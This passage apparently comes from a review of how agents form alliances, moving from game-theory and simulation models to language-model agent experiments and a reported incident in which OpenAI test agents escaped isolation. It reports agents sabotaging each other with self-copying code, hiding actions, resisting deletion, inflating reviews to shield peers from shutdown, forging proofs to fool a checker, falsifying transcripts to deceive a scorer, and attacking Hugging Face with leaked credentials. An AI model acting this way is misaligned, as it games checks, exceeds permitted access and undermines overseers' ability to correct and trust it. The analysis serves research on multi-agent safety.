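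Axelrod and Bennett tested the model on 17 European states with data from 1936. They estimated propensities from ethnic ties, religion, border disputes, types of government and past wars. Of the 65,536 ways to divide 17 states into at most two camps, only two were stable. The one with lower energy matched the sides of the Second World War except for Poland and Portugal. A random division would place at least 15 states correctly about 0.2% of the time.

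The physicist Serge Galam disputed what this success means. In physics, a system has *frustration* if no arrangement can satisfy every pair, as with the three mutual enemies A, B and C. Axelrod and Bennett based several conclusions on such conflicts, but in *Comment on "A landscape theory of aggregation"* (1998), Galam argues that the model they derived from their data contains none. If he is right, no two enemies had to share a camp the way B and C do, and the model succeeded by keeping friendly states together. Its success is then no evidence that a common enemy unites hostile states. *Response to Galam's Comment* (1998) cites the model's successful predictions, but these don't answer the objection.

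### Teams that form and dissolve

Agents can also form groups without an enemy. *Non-Cooperative Dynamics of Multi-Agent Teams* (Axtell, 2002) models agents that produce more together than apart. Each agent divides its time between work and leisure, and can move to another team whenever it would be better off there.

Suppose a team's output is the square of its members' total effort, and members share it equally. Each agent has 1 unit of time, and its payoff is the square root of its share of output multiplied by its leisure. If every agent chooses the effort that is best for itself, the results are:

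| Team size | Effort of each member | Share of output | Payoff of each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.385 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.544 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.481 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.388 |

Members of a team of four free ride, so each gets less than the 0.77 they would get if all of them worked as hard as a lone agent. The team still forms because its members do better than they would alone. It also tends to grow too large. Four is the best size for its members, but teams in this model can't turn newcomers away, and an agent whose only alternative is to work alone gains by joining until the team has 20 members.

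Large teams are also unstable because members overcorrect for each other's effort. In this example, an agent cuts its effort by a third of any increase in its teammates' total effort. If all five members of a team work slightly too hard, each responds to the other four by cutting back more than the original excess. All of them then work too little, and the swings keep growing. Axtell proves that any mix of agents has a maximum stable team size when members share at least part of the output equally. Teams of any size are stable if pay is fully proportional to effort.

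Axtell then simulated a million agents that all started alone. From time to time, each agent reconsidered its effort and compared its team with another chosen at random. Teams formed, attracted free riders and eventually broke up, but the distribution of team sizes became stable.

*120 Million Agents Self-Organize into 6 Million Firms* (Axtell, 2016) extended the model to the size of the US private-sector workforce. Each month, about 4% of the agents compared staying at their current firm with joining one of two to six others in their social network or starting a new one. The simulation settled at about 6 million firms with an average of 20 workers, and about 3 million agents changed firms each month. These figures are close to US data, but Axtell chose the model's settings to fit such data, so the match is weaker evidence than a prediction would be.

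Neither simulation includes an attacker. Axtell ended the 2002 paper by asking whether a self-organised team might resist "invaders" better than one strong but brittle agent. He did not test this.

### Alliances that no one chooses

Ecologists and physicists use the term *defensive alliance* for a group of species that protect one another from invaders. The species in these models follow fixed rules about which species replaces which. They don't make choices, so their alliances are not coalitions in the strict sense. The models show which combinations of species survive an attack.

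In *Competition among alliances of different sizes*, de Oliveira and Szolnoki (2022) placed six species, numbered 0 to 5, at random on a square grid. Neighbours either invade each other or swap places, and the rules allow alliances of three sizes:

- Species 4 and 5 don't invade each other but can swap places. If species 0 attacks species 4, a neighbouring 5 can take 4's place and invade 0.
- Species 0, 4 and 3 form a cycle like rock, paper, scissors, in which 0 beats 4, 4 beats 3 and 3 beats 0. If species 1 attacks 4, a neighbouring 0 can invade 1. Species 1, 2 and 5 form a similar cycle.
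- Species 0, 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle of four, in which each beats the next and 3 beats 0. If species 4 attacks 2, a neighbouring 1 can invade 4.

The pair, species 4 and 5, won under most settings. When they swapped places in more than about 3% of their encounters, they took over the whole grid however fast the other species invaded. In one run, only 5 in 10,000 encounters between the pair and the cycle of four led to an invasion. The pair still won, though it typically took about a million rounds.

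De Oliveira and Szolnoki explain that the pair needs only one partner nearby to block an invader. In a longer cycle, the species that could stop the attack may arrive too late, especially if the members replace one another slowly. But when species 4 and 5 rarely swapped places, the cycle of four could beat both the pair and the cycles of three. A cycle of three does badly if one of its invasion rates is much lower than the others, because one species then fills large areas with no protector nearby.

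AI agents could go through a similar process without deciding to cooperate. If developers keep and copy whichever agents survive attacks, pairs that cover each other's weaknesses may become common. Whether a small group would beat a large one depends on how quickly the right helper can reach the agent under attack. A warning sent over a network can reach every member at once, which removes much of the advantage that pairs had on the grid.

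### Why trained agents failed to ally

*Reinforcement learning* trains an agent by trial and error to earn more reward, so programmers don't have to specify how it should treat others. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) asked whether agents trained this way would learn to ally. Their games were *zero-sum*, meaning that the players' gains and losses add up to zero. With three players, two can still gain at the third's expense.

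In a three-player game, an *alliance dilemma* arises when one player's behaviour leaves the other two in a social dilemma. Both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each is tempted to exploit a cooperative partner or afraid of being exploited. Among 1,000 randomly generated three-player games with two possible actions per player, 54% contained such a dilemma.

Two of these games show why learning fails. Suppose A always chooses the same action, and B and C each decide whether to copy it. In Matching, a player who acts differently from the other two loses, while in Odd One Out that player wins everything.

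| What B and C do | Payoffs in Matching | Payoffs in Odd One Out |
|---|---|---|
| Both copy A | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| One copies A | 1/2 for the one that copies, 0 for the other | 0 for the one that copies, 1 for the other |
| Neither copies A | 1/2 each | 0 each |

In Matching, B and C do best together if neither copies A. But B never gets less by copying A than by not copying, and gets more whenever C copies. Agents that started with any uncertainty about what to do therefore learned to copy A, and each got 1/3 instead of 1/2. In Odd One Out, the safe choice is never to copy, and both agents tended to learn this, which left A with the whole prize. If they had taken turns copying A, each would have averaged 1/2, but that requires coordination.

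The third game, Gifting, lasts longer. Three players start with five chips each, and on every turn a player must either give one of its own chips to another player or discard it. Whoever ends up with the most chips wins, and tied players split a prize of 1. If everyone discards, all three tie and get 1/3 each. If B and C give each other their chips while A discards, they get 1/2 each and A gets nothing. But once C has given B a chip, B does better to discard than to give one back.

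Hughes and colleagues trained three agents independently, and all of them soon learned to discard everything. At the start of training, agents act more or less at random, so a gift strengthens a rival without making a return gift more likely. Each agent therefore learns to stop giving before the others can learn to reciprocate. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one agent with a program that reciprocated by copying another agent's moves, that agent learned to give, and the pair won together.

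### What contracts changed

Hughes and colleagues then let agents propose contracts. On each turn, an agent could name a partner, an action for that partner and an action of its own. If two agents proposed the same contract, both had to carry it out. When only two of the three agents could make contracts, they learned to exchange chips with each other and shut the third out. When all three could, they competed for partners, and agents that signed more contracts tended to collect more chips.

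Alliances also formed when the game punished broken promises instead of forcing agents to keep them. An agent that failed to carry out a promise within six time steps lost 1 point, as much as the whole prize. Untrained agents broke promises by accident, so they would have learned not to sign anything. Hughes and colleagues therefore made agents propose randomly chosen contracts during training, at least half the time when they were free to sign one. The agents first signed agreements to discard chips, then discovered that agreements to exchange them earned more points. They gave less than under binding contracts, probably because some agents still broke their promises.

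These alliances were self-organised in that agents chose their own partners, but the experimenters supplied the contracts, the enforcement and, in the version with penalties, the practice. The alliances also depended on having a rival, since two players alone would tie whether they exchanged all their chips or discarded them. The third player was competing for the same prize, not attacking, so the experiment is evidence about resource competition and not about defence.

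Hughes and colleagues used small neural networks that learned each game from scratch. The more recent *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) gives trained agents another way to build trust. In its method, COOPER, agents learn from ordinary rewards how to rate one another, using direct dealings and gossip, and how to act on those ratings. A bad reputation could in principle replace the penalty for breaking a contract, although COOPER is meant to promote cooperation in general rather than alliances against a rival.

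In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026), twelve agents in three groups of four earn more reward when more members of their group choose the same action. Midway through training, the experimenters swap two agents between groups, so the agents have to learn to coordinate with new partners. The experimenters chose the members of each group, so the groups are not self-organised. The experiment tests a method for detecting coalitions from agents' internal representations, which might reveal coordination that does not appear in their messages.

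There is little evidence on whether trained agents form alliances on their own, partly because researchers have built fewer tests suited to the question. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) notes that standard tests have mostly covered pure cooperation or pure competition, and mixed cases less systematically. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) lets players form temporary teams in a game of conquest, but the players are language models.

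### When helping pays

Axtell's teams form without promises because members gain immediately from pooling their work. Species 4 and 5 protect each other just by being close together. In Gifting, by contrast, an agent gives up a chip now and benefits only if its partner later returns the favour. These agents formed alliances only when a copying program or an enforced contract made a return likely. Repeated contact was not enough, since the independently trained agents stopped giving even though they played together throughout training.

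The same difference matters for B and C on the shared server. B may install a shared filter without a promise from C, because B benefits from it at once. If B lends C processor time to recover from an attack, B gives up that time before getting any benefit, so it needs a further reason to help, such as an enforceable promise or a group reward.

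## Experiments with language-model agents under competition or attack

Language-model agents may not need the enforced contracts that got small trained networks to cooperate in Gifting, because they were trained on text full of promises, alliances and betrayals and can put offers to other agents into words. Experimenters have now tested such agents under pressures including resource shortages and sabotage and cheating by other agents.

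### Competition for a scarce resource

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents simultaneously decided whether to request one unit of a shared resource. Each run lasted 30 to 100 rounds, with one or two units available per round. If demand stayed within the limit, the agents that requested a unit scored +1 and the rest scored −1. If demand exceeded it, the scores were reversed. The agents knew the number of players and units, and they saw total demand in recent rounds. They could not send messages, and nobody told them that the other players were also language models.

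When four language-model agents competed for two units of a resource, demand exceeded the limit in 72.5% of rounds with larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 53.8% with smaller ones. Both groups did worse than four agents flipping coins, which would have exceeded the limit in 31% of rounds. Mori and Johnson caution that the runs with larger and smaller models also differed in other ways, so model size may not explain the gap.

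The "tribes" are three clusters from a later step in the analysis, in which Mori and Johnson pooled 154 agents from 43 runs and used an algorithm to sort them by behavior.

| "Tribe" | Share of all agents | Rounds in which a member requested a unit | Longest wait for a unit, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48% | 85% | 35 rounds |
| Aggressive | 27% | 59% | 11 rounds |
| Conservative | 25% | 20% | 74 rounds |

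The tribes are clusters of similar behaviour, not coalitions. Most members of a tribe never met, because they took part in different runs. The prompts account for much of the sorting. Mori and Johnson's prompts gave most agents a personality, and 73% of the optimistic agents ended up in the Opportunistic cluster, while 58% of the cautious ones ended up in the Conservative cluster.

Two agents could form a real alliance in this game. Suppose A, B and C compete for one unit, and B and C always make opposite choices. If A holds back, B or C gets the unit. If A requests it, demand exceeds the limit, and the ally that held back scores. One ally therefore scores in every round, and A never does. By swapping roles, B and C could each score half the time.

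Such an alliance would lower an index that Mori and Johnson calculate, which equals 3 when the choices of three agents are unrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. The index would be at most 1.8 if B and C swapped roles regularly, or about 2.6 if each agent's choice also flipped at random 15% of the time, as it did in some runs. It was between 2.88 and 2.98 in the four groups of three agents that shared a personality, and 2.80 in a control group that chose by coin flip. No pair in those four groups seems to have found the arrangement, as might be expected when the agents could not talk or see who had requested what.

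Johnson ran a similar game with seven agents and varied the supply from one to six units. The agents used small, old models that predicted the next demand figure from past ones, and a separate program turned each prediction into a decision. In some runs, the program also contained a rule for forming tribes. An agent gained loyalty to its tribe from shared success, and when its loyalty ran low, it moved to the tribe whose disposition was closest to its own. The agents usually ended up in two opposing tribes of three, with one agent on its own.

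Tribes reduced the overload rate by about 12 percentage points when the resource was scarce, because two blocs of three cause smaller swings in demand than seven agents acting together. When the resource was plentiful, tribes made overload slightly more common. These comparisons measure only the effects of tribes. The same split was typical under scarcity and abundance, so scarcity doesn't seem to have caused it, and Johnson leaves open whether agents would form such groups without the rule.

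Johnson also reports that some agents benefited from the worst shortages. Holding back when demand exceeds supply counts as a win in this experiment. With one unit for seven agents, those that acted on their model's forecast won 84% of rounds. Demand exceeded supply in 91.5% of rounds, and nobody gets a unit in such a round, so these agents can have obtained the resource in at most 8.5%. Most of their wins therefore came from holding back, not from seizing the resource as a faction.

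Mori and Johnson summarise an earlier experiment by Takata and co-authors that placed 20 agents around a bar with limited room and let them talk. The agents formed social groups, and attendance settled slightly above the bar's capacity. They also developed a wish to go to the bar that their prompts had not specified, so sociable habits learned from human text may explain the groups just as well as scarcity does.

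The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue did not form a group. Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents agree on rules might prevent such failures, depending on the agents' prompts and motives and how readily the model collaborates.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* that agents cooperated even without exchanging messages. The agents, which ran on Google's Gemini Pro, bid for shares of a resource. The game is the same as the contest over processor time, except for the prize. With two agents and a prize worth 2, each agent bids 0.5 in equilibrium and nets 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but nets 0.9.

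The agents' behaviour depended on their instructions. Agents told to maximise their payoff in the current round settled at the equilibrium. Those told to maximise their total over many rounds changed their bids only slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. Under a third prompt, agents were told that everyone gains if all bids fall together, and were advised to signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. They then cut their bids and came close to the best joint outcome. In one run, the first agent bid 0.1 while the second bid 0.2. The first got only a third of the resource but netted 0.57, more than before, so it kept its bid low and waited for the second to follow.

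Yao and colleagues also had two agents play a version of Cournot competition. Both began at the equilibrium, where each produced 5 units and earned 25. One cut its output to 4, which lowered its own profit to 24 and raised the other's to 30. The other agent cut back too, and by the fifth round both produced 3.75 and earned 28.1. When the experimenters made one agent overproduce, the other retaliated, but it returned to 3.75 after the first cut back. Cooperation faded near the last round, when few future profits were left to protect.

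These agents maintained a cooperative arrangement without messages or binding contracts, which the independently trained agents in Gifting failed to do. But Yao and colleagues had suggested the strategy in the bidding game. Everyone in the game could also join the arrangement, so there was no rival to ally against. With more than two agents, cooperation also required each agent to see what every other agent did. When they saw only the total, they acted erratically, even though an agent needs only the total to work out its payoff. Mori and Johnson's agents also saw only totals, which may help explain why they did so badly.

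Among these experiments on scarcity, the clearest alliance of two agents against a third formed in Huang and colleagues' queue for a graphics processor. An agent there could do a favour for a particular agent, and that agent could see who had helped it. Neither was possible in Mori and Johnson's game.

### Incompatible tasks on one server

The three agents in Anthropic's turf war experiment could communicate by leaving notes in files on their shared server. All the models tested soon assumed the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and some of their sabotage used self-copying programs.

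In the episodes that ended well, the agents worked out that the others were following conflicting orders and were not hostile. They left messages apologising for the sabotage, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in. Almost all episodes with Mythos 5 ended this way or with another agreed settlement. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models ended within two hours. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left dozens of conflicts unresolved after four hours.

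The newer models used more force than the endings suggest. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model is not necessarily more cooperative and may take forceful action sooner. It suspects that the older models escalated because they did not consider what the other agents were trying to do.

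A truce counts as a coalition, though it protects its members from each other rather than from an outsider. Anthropic does not describe any alliance of two agents against the third. One could still have occurred, because if two agents locked out the third and then agreed to a truce, Anthropic might have classified the outcome as either force or truce.

The contest model gives a reason to expect few such pairs. Only one version of the program could survive, so two allies who beat the third agent would have had to fight each other next. In the model, this second fight makes allying worse than standing alone. Asking a human for help avoids the problem, because neither agent has to win the second fight.

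The turf war would be a better test of alliances if B and C both had orders to rewrite the program in Rust and A had orders to use Go, so that B and C shared a goal and a rival. B and C might work together only because their tasks matched, so the experimenters would also need runs in which A was on the server but had unrelated work. If B and C cooperated more when A had the conflicting task, the difference would be due to the conflict.

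### Phishing, false information and liars

*AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes a test called Emergence World 2, in which the startup Emergence built seven identical domains, each run by different models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Over 16 days, the company introduced unusual events such as simulated phishing attacks (messages that trick the recipient into giving something away) and misinformation campaigns. Afterwards, the agents gave in to social pressure, developed a language that human observers found hard to follow and tried to hide what they were doing.

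In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" one of their peers. They acted together against a supposed threat, but this made the group no safer because the information was false. An infiltrator could similarly exploit the trust between allies to turn a group against one of its members. In other cases, the agents believed that humans might end the experiment and looked for ways to survive deletion. Angelo (2026) adds in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* that agents easily teamed up to get around safety restrictions. Angelo counts eight simulations, while Barkley counts seven domains.

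The findings come from Emergence itself, which earns money by helping small businesses build AI applications and so benefits from attention to the behaviour of agents. Barkley does not report how often agents cooperated before and after an attack. Such figures would be hard to interpret anyway, because the company's researchers say that the agents adapted to one another over time. If phishing began on day 8 and a group formed on day 10, the agents may have grouped because of the phishing or because they had shared a world for ten days. Running an identical domain on the same model without phishing would separate the two explanations.

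Two of Anthropic's experiments measure skills that a joint defence would need. One tests whether an agent can detect a lying source, since an agent that can't may be safer without allies. The agent had to choose between options such as routes, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that any source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could in principle catch the liar through contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still decided correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

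The other experiment tested whether a group listens to a member with important information. Four agents discussed two options and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own, which together favoured the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, while groups running on the other models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent that knew all the facts was almost always right. So if each agent on a server had seen a different small sign of an attack, groups running on most of these models might do worse than one agent that had seen all the signs.

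### Protecting another model from shutdown

Researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses tested how AI models respond when another model is threatened with shutdown. They tested seven leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). The results suggest that an agent assessing another agent's work may be too generous if it thinks a poor review could lead to the other's shutdown. The article also describes models saving another model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

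This behavior helps a model under threat, but it isn't yet a coalition, because the protected model does not have to do anything or even know about the help. Two agents that reviewed each other generously would form a coalition only if each did so because of what it expected from the other. The threat also comes from the people who run the system, who are entitled to shut it down, so a group that formed this way would be resisting human oversight rather than an attacker.

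A model may review other AI systems generously because it is reluctant to give any assessment that leads to serious harm, whoever suffers it. This would be a simpler explanation than loyalty to them. Experimenters could test it by having the same model review identical work by a human employee who might lose their job. If the model inflated the employee's reviews just as much, general leniency would explain the result. If it inflated reviews only for other AI models, the explanation would have to involve something it shares with them. Experimenters should also vary the consequences of a bad review, from none to shutdown, so that any change in the scores can be attributed to the threat.

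### Agents that turned on cheats

In a study at Google DeepMind, some agents acted against others that were cheating. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues asked 100 agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents were told to collaborate and could use a public message board, private messages and a shared library of every accepted proof. They were also told not to cheat and that any attempt to get around the checks would be rejected. Each problem went permanently to the first agent to submit an accepted proof.

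After almost an hour, the agents had legitimately solved 37 problems. One agent then discovered that it could make a problem trivially true by redefining its symbols, and the automatic checker accepted the result. The library published these false proofs along with the genuine ones, and other agents learned the trick from them. Within 27 minutes, the remaining 34 problems were marked as solved.

Nine of the 100 agents used the trick readily. Another five hesitated but gave in when they saw that cheats went unpunished and the supply of problems was shrinking. Twenty-four refused and protested in some way. The other 62 did not notice the cheating and worked until no problems were left. Almost two thirds of the agents that knew about the cheating opposed it. According to The Next Web, the same pattern appeared in independent runs.

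Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes several of the protests. One agent, prover-beta, demanded in bug reports that the cheats be disqualified and wrote in its research journal that it would stop proving until integrity was restored. Prover-rho warned everyone on the message board. Prover-phi asked the organisers to take away the cheats' credit and reopen the problems. It also guessed that the exercise was a test of the agents' behaviour, and an agent that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

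The 24 protesters may not all have acted as a group. Prover-beta decided on its own to boycott, and prover-rho left the simulation after giving its warning. The technology site tbreak notes that all the agents ran on the same model with the same core instructions and differed mainly in their assigned mathematical specialities. Several copies may have discovered the fraud and objected to it separately. Some agents did coordinate, though. In *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, skybrian quotes a reply in which one agent, having checked the suspicious proofs at another's request, explains the trick. The evidence therefore supports a loose, self-organised coalition of unknown size among some of the protesters.

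The coalition gave its members no protection. According to Clark's extracts, agents could not challenge a claim, remove a false proof or punish a cheat, and nobody read their complaints during the run. Paglieri and colleagues, quoted by tbreak, call this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". They recommend penalties that increase with repeated offences, ways to resolve disputes and giving agents a say in the rules.

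Such powers might help, as penalties for broken promises did in Gifting, but the study does not test them. If any agent could delete a proof from the library, for example, a cheat could delete an honest one and claim the problem for itself. Requiring several agents to agree on a deletion would make this harder, but even a short vote might take too long when a problem disappears every 48 seconds.

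It is also unclear whether the protesters objected to fraud itself or to losing credit. Because each problem went to the first agent with an accepted proof, every accepted false proof took an opportunity away from the others. The experimenters could separate these motives by letting several agents receive credit for the same problem, so that cheating would no longer take opportunities from honest agents. If honest agents still protested just as often, competition for problems would not explain the protests.

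The library spread the trick, but it also let the protesters see the false proofs. Paglieri and colleagues therefore argue against simply cutting off communication, and The Indian Express quotes their warning that agents without legitimate channels tend to create hidden ones. The experiment supports this warning less well than it supports keeping communication open, because all its agents had official channels from the start.

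### Runs without the threat

Johnson's was the only experiment on resources, conflict or cheating that varied the severity of the threat, and a fixed rule produced its tribes. The others show how agents behaved under pressure, but not how many would have formed groups without it. Each would need a different comparison to show that.

| Experiment | Pressure on the agents | Comparison that would isolate its effect |
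|---|---|---|
| Mori and Johnson's game | Fewer units than agents | Enough units for everyone, with and without messages |
| Anthropic's job queue | Too little bandwidth | Enough bandwidth for every job, with and without a forum |
| Anthropic's turf war | Conflicting orders | Three agents with compatible orders on the same server |
| Emergence World 2 | Phishing and misinformation | The same model in a domain without attacks |
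| Google DeepMind's study | Cheats that use up the problems | A reliable checker, or credit for every valid solution |

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) shows why such comparisons matter when a behaviour seems to spread between agents. It describes networks of 256 agents, where each network had one planted cheater. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, so they cannot have copied a neighbour. To test whether large teams or failing teammates caused this cheating, a separate experiment put agents in teams of 7 or 256 and showed them either an empty record or the work of six honest agents whose code had failed a faulty test. DeepMind's run has no such comparison, so some of the 14 agents that cheated might have found the trick without help.

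The same problem affects groups that form for defence. Agents that can send messages may often form groups even without an attack, and agents under attack may fail to form groups if they can't send messages. Separating the effect of an attack from the effect of messaging requires four sets of runs, with and without messages both when there is an attack and when there isn't.

Testing whether a threat makes agents group also takes many runs. If agents grouped in 60% of runs under attack and 45% of runs without one, an experimenter would need about 170 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. About 100 of each would do if the rates were 60% and 40%. Anthropic's 120 episodes per model would be enough to detect that larger difference if it ran as many without the conflict, but Huang and colleagues' six queue trials would be far too few.

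## Groups that AI agents formed outside planned experiments

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing formed a group that nobody had planned. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident (2026), OpenAI calls this the first known case of a collective of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

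*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the group. The investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, and spent six days at OpenAI. They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. They traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and estimate that the transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the board's activity. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and removed some details before publication.

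Nobody could read so much text in six days, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, did most of the analysis. Wijk and colleagues warn that the analyzing agents made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. Message counts are therefore more reliable than claims about motives.

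### From a request for help to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specific software flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Some of the tasks are accidentally impossible because the flaw doesn't give enough access. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. From 7 July, it ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, each in its own closed environment, and let some of them work for days. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

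All the agents got their software packages from one shared service, where they could also leave traces that others could see. Late on 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents using the service, guessed that some might have the same task, and left a note asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953.

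The agents pooled what they knew. Within an hour, one of them suggested a general way to work out the answer to any task, and another later confirmed that it worked. Submitting that answer would have been enough to pass. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who hadn't used the assigned flaw. Over the next day and a half, the group worked mostly on ways to deceive the scorer, and as a result about 7% of the transcripts contain small falsified entries.

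Agents with the same task looked for one another and formed what they called "exact task teams". PHASEONE10841 gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computation budget, which let it run for longer. The newcomer became the group's main organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments, which made up about 20% of those on the board on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this organiser. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%.

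Of about 75,000 messages and files that Wijk and colleagues could sort by type, half shared information or ideas, a quarter asked for something, and only 5% coordinated work, such as by claiming a job or telling others to wait. The agents developed rules for shared resources, including owners, holds and vetoes, but followed them unevenly. In one team, a shared file disappeared and the agent responsible for it didn't respond. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file, and the owner later thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and went ahead when none did.

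Some agents looked for others that had little budget left and persuaded them to risk their own tasks on experiments that might teach the group something. Several of these recruits crashed or ended their own runs.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same search for information about the scorer. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to obtain data from the company's servers. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% soon joined, although some may have taken part only briefly. Agents that first found the board during the attack also joined very quickly. By the afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files on the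 board concerned the attack.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the agents' runs. All eleven agents that the analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack were gone by early that day. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

The group was an alliance because its members kept their own tasks and made their own decisions. It was also self-organised, since the agents chose to join and nobody at OpenAI assigned them. Its coordinators gave it some central direction, but many agents never received an assignment from the main organiser, and the group kept working after others took over much of the organiser's role.

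### Why agents joined the attack

Wijk and colleagues had their AI analysts examine 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. Each agent could have several reasons for joining.

| Reason that the agent gave in its reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
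| Credentials or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
| Seeing what it could find | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of work | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective, or returning a favour | 21 |

About 60 of them joined mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 joined mainly to find solutions or records. Neither is a form of defence. The figures are rough, because Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the classifications carefully. They also cover only agents that joined at the peak, so they don't show how these agents differed from the few that stayed out, or why agents first joined the board.

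Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful. Other agents' behaviour also influenced them. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued because the task was impossible and its "peers" were "doing it". Another read about the attack, called it malicious and stayed away. In a separate case, an agent asked the group for permission to email a dataset's owner. A second agent vetoed the request as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent obeyed, though ethical objections rarely had this much effect.

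No agent tried to tell a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some agents in Google DeepMind's study did protest against cheating, but the cheating deprived them of problems they could have solved, whereas an agent in ExploitGym lost nothing when another one cheated. The groups also had different kinds of members. Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the board probably attracted agents less likely to object.

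Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free riding. An agent gives up almost nothing by sharing a finding or a warning, but that doesn't explain why agents ran experiments that could end their own chances.

### Whether a threat brought the agents together

The agents in the OpenAI incident formed their group when nobody was attacking them, no stronger agent was trying to absorb them, and they weren't competing for a prize. OpenAI scored each agent separately, so one agent's success didn't reduce another's chances. Models of alliances most clearly predict a group when goals are non-rival in this way. Anthropic's turf war, where the goals were rival, led to sabotage instead. The agents in the OpenAI incident clashed mainly over shared tools and files, when some overwrote others' work or ignored a request to wait.

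The closest thing to a threat at the start was the prospect of failure. That prospect existed before the group formed, because PHASEONE10841 asked for help only after giving up on solving its task as intended. Task difficulty also seems to have affected which agents took part. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the 22% that no model had ever solved, so a task from that set was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task.

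This comparison is not controlled, because an agent with a solvable task may finish before it has time to find the board. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part. Difficulty alone was not enough to make agents join. If 20,000 agents were running, only 6% joined the board, although more than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved.

The agents faced an obstacle that they could overcome more easily by pooling their work, and no one was trying to harm them. If the risk of failure counts as a threat, the group might still meet all three conditions for threat-driven grouping. The risk came first, the group improved its members' chances by finding an answer that would have passed, and few agents would have joined without the risk. But by that standard, students who meet to work on a hard problem are also defending themselves.

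The scorer's supposed check on transcripts looks more like a threat, because the agents thought it could disqualify them for something they had already done. They warned newcomers that looking at the answers to their own tasks would ruin their chances. These warnings were a joint defence against a danger that didn't exist. Belief in the check shaped what the group did, but it doesn't explain the first request for help, which came from an agent with no answer to hide.

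The clearest defence against a danger arose inside the group on 13 July. At about 07:00, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. Another agent worried that someone might do this on purpose. By 07:33, one of the coordinators, citing the impersonation, had begun to sign its messages with a cryptographic key so that others could check that later messages came from the same sender. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages. However, the group already existed before the incident. The signatures reduced the danger, but only a small minority of agents used them, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it.

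### What happened when the group lost its channel or its members

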